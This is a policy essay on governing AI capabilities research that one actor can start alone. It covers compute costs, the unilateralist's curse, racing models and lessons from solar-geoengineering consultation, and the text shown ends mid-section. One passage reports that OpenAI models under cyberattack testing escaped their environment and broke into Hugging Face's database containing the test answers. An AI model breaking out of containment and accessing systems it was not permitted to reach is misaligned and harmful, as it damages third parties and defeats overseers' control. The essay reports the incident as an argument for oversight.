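# Norms for AI capabilities research that one company or state can start alone

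## What the research is, and how little it takes to begin

Capabilities research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more, or do the same with less computation or data. For example, a team might look for a way to teach a language model as much from half the text. Unlike building a particle accelerator, much of this work requires no outside approval or funding, so a company or state with an idea and some suitable chips can start alone.

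Unilateral research is research that one actor can begin without anyone else's consent or resources. A company begins such research when it reassigns some of its own chips to testing a new training method. Because it needs no approval from a funder or licensing body at that point, many proposals for steering such work rely on norms. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, whether or not it is also law. For example, many researchers expect a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it, and they criticise companies that skip the tests. Proposed norms for capabilities research include consulting the public, publishing plans and results, admitting outside assessors, voluntarily pausing a line of research, and limiting the use of the finished system.

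External oversight is review by people outside the organisation who can see the work and can object to it or stop it. One example is review by an independent assessor who reads the plan for a large training run and can advise against it. Review by a company's own safety committee does not count as external oversight. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Engineers deploy an unreleased model internally when they use it to write the code for their next experiment.

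Much of the worry about unilateral research rests on the claim that it takes few resources to start. That claim holds up fairly well, but finding out whether an idea works in the largest models takes considerably more.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in chips. A common unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly a thousand trillion of these operations a second.

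Barnett (2025) tested the claim directly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. He reviewed the published accounts of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and of the earlier models they build on. From these he listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He included an idea only if the developers had used it, however famous it was.

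For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total number of operations used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware could run, since some ideas need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can show that the results match without training a whole model, but testing them can still require a large cluster.

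Six entries give an idea of the spread. The last column converts Barnett's hardware speeds into H100s.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into reusable fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of most current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Spreads one training run over a very large cluster | Negligible | 480 |
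| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a costly step inside the Transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divides compute between model size and data | 1 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 4 × 10²³ | Not reported |

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a strict limit on compute would have ruled out. A limit of eight H100s, the number in one standard server, would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit of around 10²¹ operations, the compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Eight H100s would take about a day and a half to perform that many operations at full speed, and several days in practice. They could run the experiments behind the Transformer in less than an hour and a half at full speed.

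The share of innovations that fits on eight H100s is probably somewhat under half, because the two limits exclude different innovations. PTD-P, for example, is well under the limit on operations but exceeds the limit on hardware by a factor of sixty. In Barnett's table, only ten or eleven of the 36 innovations are clearly within both limits. The original papers give no hardware figure for 13 of the 36, and ten of those used more than 10²² operations.

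The date of an innovation matters more than either of these points. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, seven of them more than fifty times as much. Barnett finds that computation per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations with negligible operations, while the hardware behind innovations grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. The finding that half of the innovations fit on one server therefore describes the decade to 2024 better than it describes current frontier work.

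Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published, so they may understate the resources the research took. But they may also overstate what a small group would need, because the researchers in his sample had little reason to economise. A group with eight chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

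### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The missing tests at larger scale matter because some ideas look unremarkable until someone tries them on a big model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which bring similar benefits in small and large training runs, from compute-dependent ones, which bring large benefits in large runs but little benefit, or even harm, in small ones. It classes FlashAttention as compute-independent and the Transformer as compute-dependent.

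A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs twenty units and the new one needs one, the gain is 20×. In one set of tests on small language models, combining compute-independent changes gave gains of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. So a group with very little hardware can make real progress, but it could easily discard the most important idea after testing it only on small models.

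Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* how much of past progress was compute-dependent. They trained small Transformers, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than a factor of 2 each. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, across a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of 352×.

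By this estimate, two compute-dependent changes, the move to Transformers and the better division of compute between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023. The percentage is calculated on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally. In total, a developer at the frontier gained a factor of about 3,360, while someone training small models gained less than 100.

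The 352× figure is a long extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a small error in the slope of the trend becomes a large error at 2023 budgets. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good answers), which has since become a much bigger part of training. The direction of the result seems more secure than its size, because Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar view of the Transformer using a different method.

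The Transformer is the most instructive case because it is among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute to develop, and its value grew the most with scale. Its inventors needed one machine with eight chips of a type that is now obsolete. Finding out how valuable the idea was took far larger machines, whose owners collected most of the benefit. A small group can therefore begin a line of research that it could never finish, and a larger developer can continue the work once it is published.

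### Who can afford to start

"Cheap" here describes two kinds of project. Some need only a few people and a few chips. Others may be large, but the actor already owns the machines, so it can run one more experiment without new money or outside consent.

Multi-token prediction, the entry in Barnett's catalogue that used the most compute, took about 4 × 10²³ operations, far more than a university group with one server could perform. By Barnett's estimate, developers trained the leading models of 2025 with roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, so the same experiments would take one of those developers between 0.4% and 4% of the compute for a single training run. The rising compute requirements of innovation therefore exclude small groups but hardly affect a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. If Barnett's trends hold, more and more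 of the research that one actor can start alone will be open only to actors that already own a large cluster.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, sorts the possible actors into three groups. He is a colleague of Barnett's, and he has in mind a future in which an international agreement bans some capabilities research, so he describes the actors as potential rule-breakers:

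- Covert state projects have good security and may have secret data centres. Outsiders may not know that they exist.
- Established organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, are very good at AI development, are known to the authorities and mostly obey the law.
- Academics and other researchers with few resources may act from ideological conviction. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through a fundamentally new approach, if they make any at all.

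Today most of these people break no rule, and the academics are not "rogue". The grouping is still useful because each kind of actor would face different pressures. A known company has customers, investors and a reputation to protect. A secret state project has none of these. A small group may have too little equipment for anyone to notice, and Scher considers a cluster of about eight H100s effectively undetectable.

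Scher also gives two reasons to doubt that small groups can get very far. Engineers at the large companies report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in larger ones. Few people can advance the frontier, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. He notes that it is not publicly established how much a lack of compute holds back research inside the frontier companies.

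### Fewer people for each project

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, coding and running experiments, may end the scarcity of skilled people. A project that once needed fifty specialists might then need five, leaving fewer people who could refuse to take part or raise a concern.

Most of the figures on how much research AI agents can do come from the companies that build them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep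 their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

That last figure comes closest to measuring people saved, but it is based on a hypothetical question put to people who like their tools. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that part of the improvement in success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The same account suggests that people still supply most of the ideas. The pretraining researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, to a person, though some of them described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with an AI assistant.

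Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "led", meaning that the model completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The estimated share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. People were still involved in Claude's work in every area that Anthropic measured.

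One outside body, the nonprofit METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with high uncertainty, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's findings, so outsiders have to trust METR on much of this.

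Others see less of an effect. IFP, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. This need not contradict METR's findings, because METR had access to results from unreleased models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than popular forecasts assume. Overall, the evidence supports the view that AI saves some of the skilled labour needed inside the leading companies, but it does not yet show that a handful of people can run a frontier project.

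Automation doesn't help every actor equally either. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at the company's list prices, so an outside team of ten working the same way would pay about $24,000 a day. Agents replace scarce people with compute, which frontier developers already have. These developers can also use their newest models before anyone else. A secret state project with its own data centres might gain in a similar way if it had a strong enough model, since it could recruit fewer people. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. He adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people closely, so automation could make a restriction easier to check in some places and harder in others.

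### Harm before any release

Research can hurt people who did not choose to do it, which strengthens outsiders' claim to a say in it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable, unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how the models got out of their closed environment during the test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test.

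The public had no access to the versions involved, so no rule about releasing models would have prevented the break-in. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the break-in to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never on board.

This was a break-in at one company and falls well short of the catastrophes that some researchers fear. IFP reports that, by August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed similar but less serious incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security and monitoring. OpenAI made that decision itself, as it had the decision to run the test, and American state law still requires little of companies regarding the models they use internally.

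## Why separate decisions to begin can add up to a bad outcome

Any company with models like OpenAI's could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When many actors can each start a risky project, someone is more likely to start it than if only one of them could, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this effect the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a rich landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly thought they would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this, however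 many other people had thought the idea unwise.

In the mathematical model, n actors consider the same project. Nobody knows the project's true value for everyone affected, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high, so nobody is biased. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly starts a harmful project, the chance that at least one of n independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

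Suppose five AI companies could each run an experiment whose true value is −1. Each company estimates that value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. A company starts the experiment only if its estimate is above 0, which happens with probability 0.16. All five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one starts is 0.58. With ten companies, it is 0.82.

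When any one company or state can start the research alone, the outcome depends on whoever has the highest estimate of its value, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Adding more members to the group makes the highest estimate less accurate, even though it makes the average more accurate.

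If five companies are each more cautious, the chance that at least one starts the experiment can fall to that of a single company. When the true value is −1, each would have to start with probability 0.034 instead of 0.16, because 1 − 0.966⁵ is 0.16. An estimate exceeds about 0.83 with probability 0.034, so each company should proceed only if its estimate is above that threshold, instead of above 0. This caution does little harm when a project is good. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five cautious companies would still start with probability 0.985, compared with 0.84 for a single company that uses a threshold of zero.

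In practice the companies don't know the true value, so they can't calculate the 0.83. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also calculate the threshold that gives the best average result over many projects, good and bad. If true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Real companies read the same papers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five companies would behave like one. The table also includes a middle case where the errors of any two companies have a correlation of 0.5.

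| Companies able to start | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful. If five companies with independent errors took a majority vote, they would approve the harmful experiment with probability 0.03. With identical errors, the probability would be 0.16, because the other four votes would add no information to the first. Agreement among companies with the same blind spot is therefore weak evidence that an experiment is safe.

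A shared bias is a separate issue. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that optimism can lead even a lone actor to start a very harmful project. Shared pessimism could offset the curse, but they suspect this is rare.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who act for the common good and could start or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. There are three ways to apply the principle.

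The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning. If the five companies in the example averaged their independent estimates, the probability that they would go ahead would be only about 0.01. But discussion takes time, the actors may not know of one another, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

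An actor can correct its estimate of a project's value without talking to anyone. Its decision to begin changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so it should consider what the project is probably worth in that case. If the others held back because they judged the project harmful, the actor has reason to doubt its own favourable estimate.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on this to object that the strong form of the curse only affects people who don't make the correction. But if everyone stays silent out of caution, actors can no longer infer what the others think from their silence, so each must again rely on its own judgement. A stable solution is for each actor with a favourable impression to go ahead only some of the time.

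In the post's example, 15 researchers must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has an impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions and the paper is harmful, somebody publishes it 99% of the time. Fully rational researchers with a favourable impression would publish about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published about 43% of the time, but a good paper would stay unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

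So rationality helps, but much less than talking does. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could do such calculations. The post cites research on federal auctions in which companies did avoid the winner's curse. But bidders in repeated auctions can learn from their losses, while a company considering a dangerous experiment may get no practice.

In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers identical actors who share the same aims but can't communicate. He proves that if they all follow the best common rule, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Such actors would need no penalties to keep to the rule, although they would still have to find it.

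The last way to apply the principle is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to someone else. Even an arbitrary rule works in theory. If only the tallest person in the group may decide, the probability of a bad decision returns from 0.58 to 0.16. Bostrom and colleagues suggest more realistic rules:

- Follow existing laws and customs where these prevent the curse.
- Otherwise, press for a majority vote among those able to start the project, and accept the result.
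- If no vote is possible, go ahead only if you expect that a majority would have approved.

Each rule has gaps. National laws can recreate the curse among countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. A vote among those able to start a project leaves out everyone else it would affect, as well as people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude researchers who avoided frontier work for that reason. Bostrom and colleagues also leave open whether an actor should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

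### When anyone can block a good project

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic actor then decides and a good project may never start. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest misjudgement of what would be best for everyone.

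The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one assessor can block an experiment. Suppose an experiment has a true value of +1 and five independent assessors must all approve it. If each wrongly objects with probability 0.16, the probability that at least one blocks it is 0.58. A majority vote would wrongly block it with probability 0.03. A norm that lets any concerned outside body veto research would therefore stop a lot of useful work, even if each body had good judgement.

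### Actors who want different amounts

Under the curse, everyone has the same aim and somebody misjudges the facts. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) deals with countries that may agree about the facts but want different things. His example is solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, which he expects to be cheap enough for one country to carry out alone. Unlike a free rider, who lets others pay for something expensive, a "free driver" can impose the amount it wants on everyone at almost no cost to itself.

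In the model, each country has a preferred level of cooling and is worse off with more or less. No country can easily undo another's cooling, so the country that wants the most sets the level for all.

Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The last country will supply 10. Weitzman suggests counting each unit too much as three times as bad as each unit too little, so here a country loses 0.75 for each unit above its preferred level and 0.25 for each unit below it. The combined loss is 25.5 at level 10 and 3.75 at level 1, which is the best level for the group.

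Weitzman proves that, under these assumptions, countries will reach the best level if an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a decrease needs only a quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to move from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to move from 1 to 2, which isn't enough. He admits that his proposal is almost surely naive, because countries have very rarely agreed to be bound by international votes.

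More accurate estimates would not solve this problem, because the country that wants 10 hasn't made a mistake. The model only partly fits capabilities research. Nobody can take back a published method, but frontier research is expensive, as Barnett's figures show. The model probably best fits a developer that accepts more risk than other people would. If its work goes badly wrong, they can't opt out of the consequences.

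### Rivals who cut precautions

An actor may also take a risk it dislikes because it fears a rival will get there first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

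The winning team's system works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team values a rival's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore tend to choose less safety when they have more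 rivals or more hostile ones, and more safety when skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

The next table applies their formulas to a maximum capability of 2 and gives the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
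| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

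The percentages aren't forecasts, because the teams in the model all have the same enmity and precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The reader has a point, since customers have little use for a system that ignores their instructions. OpenAI's pause after the break-in also suggests that a leading company will sometimes slow down without being forced to. Still, it seems plausible that closer and more hostile competition makes developers less cautious, even if some precautions benefit them enough to make up for the delay.

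### Objections from history and practice

The case for conformity is weakest on the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, because many advances came from people who defied the opinion of their time. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

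Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures. In past centuries, strong pressure to conform may also have held back too many projects, and the unilateralist's curse may have partly offset this. That pressure has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being first. In the working paper, they add that humanity may have been lucky. They also admit that the principle of conformity could help groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel, for example, lasts longer if each boss defers to the others. The same worry applies to a few AI companies that agree among themselves what the public should know.

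Hornbein (2020) takes the concession much further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. He argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold most people back, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for special caution, but he thinks that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning loners play only a small part. In his view, anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm.

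Readers of Hornbein's post gave two main replies. One was that some of the famous cases don't fit the model because the people involved had different values. Galileo and the Catholic Church, for example, had different ideas of the common good. The other was that the past is a poor guide because technology can now do irreversible damage, though a sceptic answered that people in every age could have said the same.

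Hornbein's list is a good argument against applying the principle to everything, but a weaker one against applying it to research that could cause severe and permanent harm, because few cases in the long record of useful dissent involved that risk. His demand that people name a specific harm is reasonable, but it's hard to meet when the experiment would itself help reveal how dangerous it is.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Many institutions already control the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally send it on for further testing, because the later tests are designed to catch them. Markets even benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people expect to fail.

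Armstrong says the curse matters most where society has no such protection. He names three areas: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. For the first, he cites experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, where researchers relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary research. He places future AI in all three areas, but not the AI of 2016. His distinction helps limit the principle of conformity. Ordinary experiments have no reason to wait for a vote under it, but research that could cause a disaster before any later check catches it needs more care.

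Another objection is that an actor may lack the power to carry out even a cheap project against opposition. Weitzman himself says a country could create its sunshade alone only "if unopposed". It would have to keep aircraft flying year after year and defend them against other states, which might threaten to attack or to counteract the cooling. Small countries and rich individuals could hardly do this, and even a major power might want its rivals' agreement first.

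For AI, this objection is stronger for large projects than for small ones. A large data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and needs a supply of chips, so governments and suppliers can obstruct it. They have much less power over a cluster too small for them to notice. Also, once somebody has published a method, stopping the original project does not remove the knowledge. The curse is therefore most realistic for small experiments and for companies that already own their machines, and least realistic for a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model openly.

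### Which norms address which failure

Outside assessment is the most direct answer to the unilateralist's curse, because it stops the most optimistic developer from deciding alone. One assessor for the whole industry, or a panel that votes, would do this without giving many people a veto. If each company chose its own assessor, the curse could return, because the most lenient assessor would approve projects that others had refused.

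Disclosing plans helps companies correct honest mistakes by combining what they know, but it does little about a company that understands the risk and accepts it. In a race, disclosure could do harm if it shows rivals how close they are to one another. A company can avoid some of this danger by giving the details only to an assessor.

Voluntary pauses give actors time to compare their estimates, and a pause that all rivals join removes the fear of losing the lead. A pause by one company does much less, because the others can continue. Deployment restrictions apply one rule to many separate release decisions. They can also reduce the reward for winning a race if they limit profitable internal use too. But they come too late if the research causes harm before any release.

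Five companies could pool all their evidence, agree on the odds of an accident and still choose a risk that most people would reject. Consulting the public before the work begins can reveal that disagreement, but a company or state willing to take more risk than everyone else can still proceed unless something gives it a reason to stop.

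## Public engagement, as tried in solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering researchers have argued since 2009 about how to consult the public before they begin. Opposition has ended some of their outdoor trials, so there is now evidence of what consultation can achieve and where it fails.

### How close the precedent is

The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would scatter reflective particles high in the atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. One country might be able to do this cheaply and alone, as in Weitzman's model. Peterson and Nicholson (2026) also raise this possibility in *When Governance Lags*. The effects would cross borders. Talati (2025) warns in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that reflecting more sunlight could shift rainfall and monsoons, benefiting some regions and creating new dangers for others.

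The word "cheap" needs as much care here as in AI. Estimates from around 2020 suggest that cooling the Earth by 1°C would cost about $18 billion a year, for some 150 specially designed aircraft carrying five million tonnes of particles. A first experiment needs only a balloon and a few kilograms of material.

Solar geoengineering differs most from AI in how visible it is. A fleet of 150 aircraft would show up on commercial satellite images. Even a small outdoor trial needs a balloon, a ship or a stretch of ice, and often a permit, so the neighbours can find out about it. An AI company has no obvious neighbours to consult, and it tests new code on machines it already owns, where outsiders can hardly tell one experiment from another.

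AI experiments are also closer to use than geoengineering experiments are. One planned geoengineering trial would have released about 2 kg of particles per flight. The first year of a real programme might release 200,000 tonnes, a hundred million times as much, and cool the Earth by only about 0.02°C. An AI developer that finds a better training method can use it in its next model straight away. People consulted about an AI experiment may therefore get no second chance to object before the developer uses the result.

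### The Oxford Principles

In 2009 a group of academics sent five principles for governing geoengineering to a committee of the British House of Commons. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, explain what each was for:

- **Regulate geoengineering as a public good.** Private companies may take part, but public bodies should regulate the work in everyone's interest.
- **Let the public take part in decisions.** Researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their consent first.
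- **Disclose plans and publish results.** This includes negative results.
- **Have independent bodies assess the effects.** They should look at social and economic effects as well as environmental ones.
- **Set up governance before deployment.** Nobody should decide to use a method until strong rules and institutions exist.

The committee endorsed the principles in 2010, although it thought some of them needed more work, and the British government then endorsed the committee's report. Scientists at an international conference at Asilomar, California, also gave the principles general support.

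In 2012 an editorial in *Nature* complained that the principles didn't tell researchers what to do. Rayner and colleagues reply that geoengineering methods differ too much for one detailed rulebook, since a machine that captures carbon dioxide inside one country raises different questions from particles that drift around the world. They compare the principles to the rule against medical negligence, which is worth having even though nobody can list every negligent act in advance. They ask researchers for a coherent account of how their project followed each principle.

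This explains why the Oxford Principles are general, but somebody still has to apply them. Rayner and colleagues point to the Belmont Principles, which protect people who take part in American medical research and are just as abstract. These influence research because review boards refer to them when deciding whether a study may go ahead, whereas the Oxford Principles had no such boards to apply them.

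The 2013 paper proposes "stage gates" to fill this gap. Before each step, from computer model to laboratory to field trial, researchers would write down how they intend to meet the principles, and a reviewer who could withhold approval would examine the plan. A university ethics committee might be enough for computer modelling, while a trial with effects across borders would need reviewers from every country it might affect. Rayner and colleagues think that a law on computer simulations would be excessive and voluntary rules for large field trials too weak.

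That scheme tightens scrutiny as research moves outdoors, which AI research never does. The newer *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research* fits AI somewhat better. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published it in 2024 after two years of discussion. It covers responsible research, climate justice, inclusive public participation, transparency and informed governance.

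Much of the AGU framework repeats the Oxford list, but Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*, written by one of the framework's contributors, identifies what is new. The AGU accepts that all research, including modelling and laboratory work, carries social and political risks. It worries most that the mere prospect of artificial cooling could weaken efforts to cut emissions. It also makes justice a separate principle and wants ethicists involved in the research. For technologies with significant risks, the AGU wants funders to require an independent body's approval before work starts, with closer scrutiny for riskier or larger projects.

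An AI version of this rule would apply based on what an experiment could lead to, wherever it takes place. But the AGU's rule relies on funders to enforce it, and a frontier developer pays for its own research.

### Who counts as affected

In the second Oxford principle, Rayner and colleagues ask researchers to notify and consult people "wherever possible" and, ideally, to obtain their consent. Each step is harder than the last. Notifying people means telling them about the research, consulting them means asking for their views while the plans can still change, and obtaining consent means waiting until they agree.

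All three depend on knowing whom to ask. Rayner and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, but acknowledge that identifying those people quickly becomes difficult. A small trial physically affects almost nobody, but if offence to moral or cultural beliefs also counts, the group may become too large to consult. They expect that capturing carbon inside one country would need only national or local agreement, while putting particles in the stratosphere would probably need global agreement.

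Global agreement may be out of reach. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, funded three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups could agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. The players representing governments argued mostly about sovereignty and strategic advantage. They also exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Simulations with 35 people can't predict what real governments would do, but ARIA notes that talks on AI safety have run into similar obstacles.

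Rayner and colleagues leave open whether any group should be able to veto a trial. If every affected group could, the most pessimistic one would decide whether the trial went ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Rayner and colleagues also point out that some societies accept a decision by a legitimate authority as consent, others expect each person to agree explicitly, and in some settings people show consent by what they buy. Paying for a chatbot is very weak evidence that someone accepts the risks of an AI company's unreleased research, though the company could claim it as consent.

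Talati complains that researchers treat engagement as a single requirement to meet. A community might help design an experiment, advise on its location, or give free, prior and informed consent, and one experiment may need all of these at different stages.

### Three cancelled trials

The British project SPICE planned to test equipment for delivering sulphate particles. After a stage-gate review, the organisers postponed the test in 2011 to consult more people, then cancelled it in 2012 amid a dispute over a patent. Rayner and colleagues say the stage gate served its purpose well. It did lead to more consultation, but because the organisers cancelled the test for other reasons, SPICE didn't show whether consultation would have gained public support.

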